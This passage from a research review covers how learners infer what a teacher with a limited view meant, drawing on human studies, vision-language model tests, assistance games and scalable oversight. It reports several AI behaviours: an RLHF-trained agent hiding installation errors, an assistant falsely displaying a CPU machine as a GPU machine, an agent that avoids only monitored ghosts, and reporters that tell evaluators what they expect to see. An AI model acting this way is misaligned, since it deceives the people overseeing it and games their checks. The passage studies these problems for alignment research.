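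The participants gave such ratings for 73 versions of the story. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. The full model infers the walker's beliefs and desires together, assuming that the walker acts sensibly given what they have seen. Another assumes that the walker always knows where every truck is, much as a naive learner assumes that its teacher sees everything. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match.

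| Model | What the walker wanted | What the walker believed | Where the hidden carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Simple cues from movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model in which the walker knows everything could not predict people's judgments about beliefs at all, and it predicted their judgments about desires less well than the full model did. Simple cues, such as which truck the walker moved towards, predicted the belief judgments roughly as well as the full model did. The stronger evidence for the full model therefore comes from the judgments about desires and from a second experiment, whose results are in the last column.

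In that experiment, 176 people watched a walker who could see more than they could. They saw the walker's path but not the three food carts the walker was looking for. They knew that the walker liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case, the walker could see the north cart from the start, went to look at the west cart and then came back to the north one. Most people worked out from this path where all three carts were. The walker would have gone on to look in the east unless the west cart was Afghani and closed. The north cart must then be Burmese and the east cart Colombian.

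These results show that people can combine what someone saw with what that person did, at least when they have time and are asked to. The first experiment made this easier by displaying the area that the walker could see at each step. It also had no right answers about what the walker wanted, because the walker wasn't real. Baker and colleagues point out that people may assume others act rationally even when they don't, so an observer's judgments could fit the model very well and still be wrong about a real person.

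### A speaker who points to the wrong box

A learner may also have to interpret someone who is mistaken. In *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication*, Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra tested whether infants can do this. An experimenter put two unfamiliar objects into two boxes and left the room. A second experimenter crept out from behind a curtain, swapped the objects and hid again. The first experimenter came back, pointed to one of the closed boxes and said there was a "sefo" in it. She then opened both boxes without looking inside and asked the infant to get the sefo.

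If the speaker had missed the swap, the object she meant was in the box she had not pointed to, and 9 of 12 infants chose that box. When she had come back in time to see the swap, 9 of 12 chose the box she pointed to. The result was clearer when she said "it" instead of "sefo". Then 10 of 12 infants chose the other box if she had missed the swap, and 11 of 12 chose the box she pointed to if she had seen the swap. A third experiment changed the wording again to check that infants weren't just responding to the phrase "what I put in here". Over all three experiments, 28 of the 36 infants whose speaker had missed the swap chose the box she had not pointed to.

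The same gesture had two meanings depending on what the speaker had seen, which comes close to the central problem of learning from a teacher with a limited view. The speaker does not seem to have given away the meaning by acting differently. A coder who watched 12 clips of her pointing and judged whether she had seen the swap was right in only 6.

However, later studies have not consistently found the same result. *Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes several attempts to repeat the experiment as having mixed results, as does *Pragmatics for infants* (Rubio-Fernandez, Southgate and Király, 2021), a commentary that Southgate co-wrote. An earlier study by Southgate and others had reported a related finding, that two-year-olds look in advance to where a person with a false belief will search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate,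 Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) tested 160 children, with two of the original researchers on the team. Only about half the children looked to where the person was about to act, and the researchers found no evidence that the children were anticipating the action. That experiment measured where children looked, not which object they fetched, so it does not directly contradict the sefo result. Still, the evidence that infants correct for a speaker's false belief is too uncertain to rely on.

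### Adults who reach for the hidden object

Adults understand that other people can't see through a barrier, but they don't always use that knowledge straight away. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) sat two people on opposite sides of a set of shelves with 16 slots. One of them, the director, told the other which objects to move. Some slots were open only on the listener's side, so the director couldn't see what was in them. In one trial there were three candles, and the smallest was in one of these slots. When the director asked for "the small candle", that had to mean the smaller of the two the director could see.

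The researchers tracked the eye movements of 20 listeners. On average, listeners looked at the smallest candle before they looked at the one the director meant. They settled on the correct candle about 1.4 seconds later than when the hidden slot held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. In 23% of trials they reached for the hidden object. They corrected themselves in about a quarter of those trials and moved the wrong object in the rest.

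Listeners might have lost track of what the director could see, so Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment with 40 people. The blocked slots stayed in the same places throughout, and the listeners put the hidden objects in them themselves. The listeners still reached for the hidden objects 20% of the time.

Keysar and colleagues argue that people sometimes begin with their own view and use what they know about the speaker to correct mistakes. This takes little effort, and in ordinary conversation the speaker can correct the listener. Tanenhaus, in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, describes the broader idea behind this argument, that keeping track of what is shared and what is private may be too demanding for live conversation.

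But Keysar and colleagues acknowledge that the results also fit a weaker conclusion. Listeners may use the speaker's view from the start, but not strictly enough to exclude every hidden object. In the five seconds before the instruction, they looked at shared objects more often than at hidden ones, which suggests some preparation. The hidden candle was also the smallest of the three, so it fitted the director's words better than the candle the director meant. If the speaker's view is one clue among several, a better match with the words may sometimes outweigh it. And in more than three-quarters of trials, listeners did not reach for the hidden object.

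Another reply is that speakers can refer to things they can't currently see, so considering a hidden object isn't always a mistake. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Rubio-Fernández on this point. The reply works well for everyday conversation, but it can't easily excuse the listeners in the second experiment, who had themselves hidden the objects from the director. The paper also cites two studies from 2010 in which adults made more errors when following a director than when following a rule that excluded the same objects. Ignoring some of the objects therefore can't be the whole difficulty, and working from another person's view seems to add to it.

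The findings of Baker and colleagues and those of Keysar and colleagues are compatible. The observers in the first study had time to think, and the researchers asked them what the walker believed. The listeners in the second had to act on an instruction as they heard it. A person may be able to work out what a teacher saw and still learn the wrong thing because they acted before working it out.

### Do current AI models make the correction?

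Researchers have given versions of the director task to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pictures of coloured blocks on a table, where a partition hid one block from a director on the far side. If the partition hid the largest block and the director asked for "the largest block", the right answer was the largest block the director could see.

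The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see in 71.3% of their answers. But when asked which block to move, they were right only 12.0% of the time, and 77.8% of their answers named the hidden block. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which young children reached for the hidden object 52% of the time and adults 24%. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right block in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none.

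The models answered without reasoning step by step, and many did better when the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see. Overall accuracy on the move rose to 59.3%. GPT-5.5 went from getting none of the 12 scenes right to getting 10 right, while GPT-5.4 still got none right. Models can show the same gap in text-only tests. Guo and colleagues cite SimpleToM, a test in which GPT-4o was much better at judging what a character knew than at predicting what the character would do.

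Guo and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, then found that the extra question can have the opposite effect. They asked each model five times about each of 160 scenes in which the hidden block was the largest. Without the question about what the director could see, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. With it, all six chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points. A question about the number of blocks on the table had little effect, so the cause was not simply having to answer another question first.

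GPT-5.5 was in both studies, and the question helped it in one and hurt it in the other, so the choice of models can't be the only reason for the reversal. The prompts also differed, and Guo and colleagues let the models reason before answering.

The models in the later study mostly reported correctly what the director could see, so they had not lost track of the director's view. They also did much better when the prompt asked which block the director meant instead of which block they would move. For the three GPT models compared on both versions, adding the question about the director's view raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points when the prompt asked what the director meant, and by 49 to 88 points when it asked for the model's own move. Guo and colleagues conclude that the question leads models to interpret "the largest block" as the largest one in their own view. The reasoning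 of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, supports this, since it took the phrase that way in 39% of cases with the question and 12% without.

GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even with the question that misled the smaller models. For the other models, a simple addition to the prompt nearly removed the error. When told that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks and so could refer only to visible ones, they reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block in fewer than 1% of replies.

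That sentence gave the models a belief model and instructions for applying it. A model that learns from people's ratings or demonstrations would usually have to work out both for itself. The director task doesn't test this, because the request already states the director's goal and the model only has to identify the right block. Berlin and colleagues' first task is closer to what such a model would face, since the learner has to decide whether the teacher left a hole empty on purpose.

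## Should the learner show the teacher more?

Most of the methods so far treat the teacher's view as fixed, but the learner often controls part of it. A robot can leave the cupboard door open, and a coding agent can turn on logging. When a limited view causes the trouble, showing the teacher more usually helps, but in some cases even an assistant with exactly the person's goals would do better to show less.

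### A shared goal that only the person knows

In an assistance game, a person (the teacher) and a machine (the learner, or assistant) act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a person and a robot preparing a meal. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) but can't tell the robot which. At each step, both add one ingredient or nothing, and both get 1 point if they make the right dish. Someone who wants soup should start with a tomato, because both dishes need bread and adding it first wouldn't help the robot work out which one the person wants.

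The person's best move therefore depends on how the robot will interpret it, which makes these games slow to solve. An earlier method considered every rule the person might follow, where a rule gives an action for each possible goal. If the person and the robot each have four actions and there are two recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations of a rule and a robot action at every step. With ten recipes, there would be more than four million. Malik and colleagues reduced the number to four, one for each robot action. They work out directly what the person would do for any plan the robot might follow. This is possible because the person is a "full information agent", who knows the goal and sees the whole state. A person who sees only part of the kitchen acts on beliefs, so the shortcut no longer applies.

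*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the version in which the person and the assistant each get their own observations and can affect what the other sees. One of its examples reverses the earlier result about hidden installation errors. The assistant tries to install CUDA and succeeds half the time. Logging is off at first, but the assistant can turn it on before the installation. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only if the installation succeeded, and gets 0.5 on average.

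The best assistant therefore turns logging on. Its reward depends on what the person can do with the log, whereas the agent trained by standard RLHF was rewarded according to the teacher's opinion of the log and so hid its errors.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

Emmons and colleagues say an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone with the first could reproduce the second without knowing anything more about the state. They call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy is less certain about what happened but can still assign accurate probabilities to it.

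An assistant may hide options to pass on something it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person can then pick any remaining version without needing to know that the assistant removed some.

This reason disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't. The assistant could then always give the fuller view, because the person could ignore the extra information and act as before. The reason also disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it observes with no drawback. Real messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect some interference to remain useful in practice. They also point out that a person who knows the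 assistant's policy learns more from the filtered list than from the full one, because the filtered list shows which versions are compatible.

The assistant may also change what a person sees to find out what they want. In another example, a person chooses between two computers on a cluster, and the assistant will later choose one on the person's behalf. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers available now have CPUs, so if the assistant displayed them accurately, the person's choice would reveal only which brand they prefer. The assistant can instead make one look like a GPU machine and learn from the person's choice which type they prefer.

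The right brand today is worth 1 and the right type later is worth 10. If the assistant starts out knowing neither preference, the honest display gives 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. The false display gives an average of 0.5 now and 10 later, for a total of 10.5. The assistant can interpret the person's choice correctly because it knows what the person saw.

The trick would be unnecessary if the person could state the preference. In theory, the person and the learner could also agree on a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer GPUs", but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They accept that asking works for a single decision, but worry that it becomes a burden when there are too many. Even then, asking once about a general preference seems better than a false display, which would stop working as soon as the person noticed that the "GPU machine"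 had no GPU.

### Sparing someone a hard choice

A person who makes mistakes may also choose better with less information. In Emmons and colleagues' example, someone has to run a command with one of two flags (optional settings). The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. With only the summary, the better flag has an expected value of 4. The person makes a Boltzmann choice with β = 1.

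| What the person reads | Apparent gap between flags | Chance of picking the better flag | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large gap | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small gap | 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 98% | 3.93 |

With the manual, the two cases average 3.86, so the summary is slightly better. The manual makes the person a little more careful when the gap is large, where they rarely make mistakes anyway, but much more careless when the gap is small.

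The summary does better in this example only because Boltzmann choosers make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues say a long manual is easier to misread, but nothing in the formula represents its length. The benefit is small, never more than about 0.09 points for any β, and only fairly reliable choosers get it. At β = 0.5, where choosers make more mistakes, the manual gives 3.71 points and the summary 3.52. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information about a single decision never hurts a sufficiently unreliable chooser. A very reliable chooser can lose slightly when the information concerns only how much better the best option is, but someone who always picks the best option loses nothing.

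### How much hiding pays

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees only the first attribute of each product. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and can hide products from the person, who then chooses among the rest. In 30,000 simulated games for each setting, an assistant that saw no second attributes always did worse the more products it hid. The more second attributes it saw, the more it gained by hiding, up to a point.

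For a person who always picks the visible product with the best first attribute, we can calculate the averages exactly.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second attributes | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Hiding the two or three products with the worst second attributes adds 0.08 points. Hiding four leaves the person no choice, so their knowledge goes unused. If the assistant could tell the person all five second attributes, that would help much more, raising the average to 1.48. Hiding helps most when the person chooses poorly. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself.

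All these benefits assume that the assistant shares the person's goal. A person looking at a filtered list can't tell whether the assistant removed incompatible versions or versions it didn't want them to install. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they hide something and let users override it. Both seem especially important when the assistant doesn't yet know the goal. In the examples with the CUDA versions and the flags, the assistant already knows what the person wants. A learner that doesn't know would also lose evidence by hiding options, because it learns from the person's choices and would never see what they might have chosen among the hidden ones.

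### A few full views among many partial ones

Showing the teacher everything every time often takes too long. Experts might need days to decide whether a large program has a security flaw. But a developer could get a few careful judgments and use quicker ones for the rest. The shopping experiment did something similar by asking for ratings after the outcome.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested such mixtures on questions with two possible answers. A small language model supplied the cheap labels, and the correct answers served as the good ones. They priced a good label at one imaginary dollar and a cheap label at ten cents. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones. The table gives the best average accuracy for each budget.

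| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Cheap labels were best on a very small budget, because a few dozen good ones could not train the model. There was no reason to buy cheap labels on a large budget. On budgets in between, the model learned roughly what the task was from the cheap labels, and training on the good ones corrected what it had learned. With a budget of $65, putting two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. Larger models seemed to need fewer good labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a test of general knowledge after training on only ten good labels.

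These cheap labels are wrong because a small model made mistakes, not because it saw less than the larger one. A teacher with a limited view makes the same mistake every time, and a capable learner can learn that mistake accurately. This difference affects which cases to check. At $257, Mallen and Belrose gained two points by buying good labels for the examples the model was least certain about. But a learner that has seen thousands of clear floors rated 8 will not be uncertain about clear floors, so nobody following this rule would ever look in the cupboard, whereas someone checking attempts at random would.

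Even random checks can fail if the learner knows when they will happen. *Gradient Routing* (2024) demonstrates this on a 5 × 5 grid with two special squares, a diamond the agent should reach and a ghost it should avoid. Each square had a fixed chance of being monitored in each attempt, and the agent could see whether it was. Under ordinary training, the agent lost a point for reaching a monitored ghost and gained a point for reaching an unmonitored ghost or the diamond, monitored or not. It learned to avoid monitored ghosts and go to nearby unmonitored ones.

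If the agent instead could not see which squares were monitored, then with 5% monitoring it would earn an average of 0.9 points for the ghost and 1 for the diamond. It would therefore prefer the diamond unless the ghost was several steps closer. A few full-view checks can be enough to change behaviour, as long as the learner cannot tell which attempts will be checked.

Discarding all the unmonitored attempts did not work either, however long training lasted. An agent trained on equally few attempts eventually learned the task when the researchers could see how every attempt ended, so the failure was not due to having less data. The remaining attempts may have been misleading, because none of them ended at an unmonitored square. *Gradient Routing* proposes keeping the unmonitored attempts and giving the agent two sub-networks. Each monitored attempt updates only the sub-network that matches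 the square reached. After training, the developers use only the diamond sub-network. With 5% monitoring, this method did about as well as the other methods did with 30%, and it had some success even with 1%. However, the test is very simple, and the method works only if the remaining sub-network can act sensibly on its own.

### Asking the learner what it knows

Sometimes only the learner has the information the teacher is missing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, examines how people could get that information. It describes a model that predicts what cameras will record after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. To predict the images, the model may have to represent the tampering internally. The problem is to train a reporter,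 a component that answers questions, to reveal the tampering.

ARC's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, describes two possible reporters that are asked whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. The direct translator answers according to what the model represents, while the human simulator answers as a person watching the camera would. Both answer "yes" if the diamond is there. If it is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

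People can supply training answers only for cases they can judge, and both reporters answer those cases correctly. The same ambiguity arose with the two evaluators who approved of the hovering robot hand. There is also no reason to expect training to favour the direct translator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the model may organise its picture of the world very differently from a person, and nobody knows how to map one onto the other. Training might instead find a reporter that translates only the observations, then fills in the rest as a person would.

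One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator distinguishes situations that look the same to a person. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random.

The studies of models' activations mentioned earlier suggest that language models hold information they don't report. *MechELK* (2026) tests a method for extracting such information from three open models. One of its data sets has 1,200 factual questions for models trained to answer wrongly while retaining the right answers. Tests like this have an answer key, so a method can score perfectly by finding what a well-informed person would say. They cannot show whether the method would work when the model holds information that no person has.

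Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to avoid the problem by describing the evaluator to the learner. In one experiment, a language model saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for approving it, depending on how easily the simulated evaluator was misled, which the prompt stated. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who could not be misled at all, a kind the model had never encountered.

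| Description of the evaluator in training | False approvals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average covers nine training runs with different results. In six, the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it kept approving wrong answers. In a second experiment, a model was trained only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when trained without the labels, but it had scored 82.0% before this training.

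The arithmetic test is also easier than the problem with the cameras. Some evaluators in training already rewarded catching an error more than missing it, so the model only had to extend a pattern. If nobody in training notices a tampered camera, there is no such pattern to extend. The method also requires an accurate description of each evaluator, which makes it a kind of belief model written in words.

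### Proposing changes the person can check

A learner can also make its work easier to see by doing less at a time. A programmer may reject a complete rewrite that would have been an improvement, because checking it would take all day, but accept a small fix. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by adding a cost of evaluation to the Boltzmann formula:

probability of accepting = σ(κ(gain in value − ρ × difficulty))

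The difficulty grows with the size of the change. The number ρ measures how strongly difficulty deters the person, and κ has the same role as β. In one of the paper's examples, the gain equals the size of the change, the difficulty is its square, ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The person accepts a change of size 1 with probability 62%, one of size 2 with probability 50% and one of size 4 with probability 2%.

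An assistant that ignored difficulty would conclude that the person dislikes large changes. To learn how much difficulty matters to someone, an assistant has to propose something fairly difficult. Zhu and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that the single most informative proposal is always one the person will probably reject. Here that proposal is a change of size 3, which the person accepts about 18% of the time. A very small change would reveal little because the person would find it easy whatever ρ was, and a very large one would reveal little because the person would almost certainly refuse it.

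An assistant can plan two proposals ahead and consider what each possible answer would teach it. In one simulated task, such an assistant had five proposals to guide a user along a path with four branches to a goal that only the user knew. When checking a proposal took the user a lot of effort, the assistant succeeded in 51.5% of 200 attempts. An assistant that also estimated this effort but planned only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%. When checking took less effort, planning two proposals ahead gave no advantage.

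A smaller task isolated the benefit of learning from the answer to a proposal. The assistant could make two proposals and use the first as a test. The full planner always tested first, and it reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of attempts. A planner that also looked two steps ahead, but did not plan for how its beliefs would change, never tested and reached the goal in 55.5%.

These users were simulated and followed the formula exactly. More importantly, difficulty in this model can make people reject good changes but never accept bad ones, because the formula uses the change's true value to the person. Yet in the experiment with time-limited evaluators, people approved more wrong programs when the code became harder to check. Smaller changes may well reduce these mistaken approvals too, but a model of that effect would have to include the person's beliefs about the change as well as the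 difficulty of checking it.

### A wider view or a better belief model?

To show the teacher more, someone has to know which hidden facts matter and be able to present them in a form the teacher can judge, but nobody has to know what the teacher would otherwise have believed. The learner can instead model the teacher's beliefs without showing the teacher the hidden facts, but it must then know how likely the teacher thought each possibility was.

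Giving the teacher a full view, where possible, requires far less data. Suppose the teacher with β at 0.1 opens the cupboard and compares the broken toys with toys left on the floor. After 100 such comparisons, the estimate of the cupboard's value has a sampling error of about 2 points either way. When the learner had to infer that value from a crash that was only a weak clue, the error was about 17 points even after 1,000 comparisons with each kind of clear floor. With the door open, the learner also doesn't need to estimate the teacher's trust.

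Showing the teacher more also makes the teacher's ratings more accurate. If the learner only models the teacher's beliefs, it can get a lower rating for choosing the better policy, as in the installation examples.

But a wider view can make the teacher's rating less accurate if it is still incomplete. Suppose the teacher opens the door and sees whole toys at the front but misses the broken ones behind them. The teacher might now rate the attempt at 10, which is 20 points too high. With the door closed, the rating was off by 18 points. A learner that assumed the teacher could see everything through the open door would repeat the naive learner's mistake. A belief model could allow for what the teacher might have missed, but it fails when its estimates are wrong or when the teacher's beliefs never distinguish two outcomes, as with the two kinds of successful CUDA installation.

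The learner can use a belief model to decide what to show. From a rating of 8 for a clear floor and a trust of 0.9, it knew only that 0.9x + 0.1y = 8, where x is the value of the box and y the value of the cupboard. Solutions such as (10, −10) and (0, 80) differ by 10 points on the box and 90 on the cupboard, so the cupboard is the better one to open. If the teacher then rates its contents at −10, the equation gives 10 for the box. This answer also depends much less on the exact trust. A learner that assumed a trust of 0.85 would value the box at 11.2 instead of 10.
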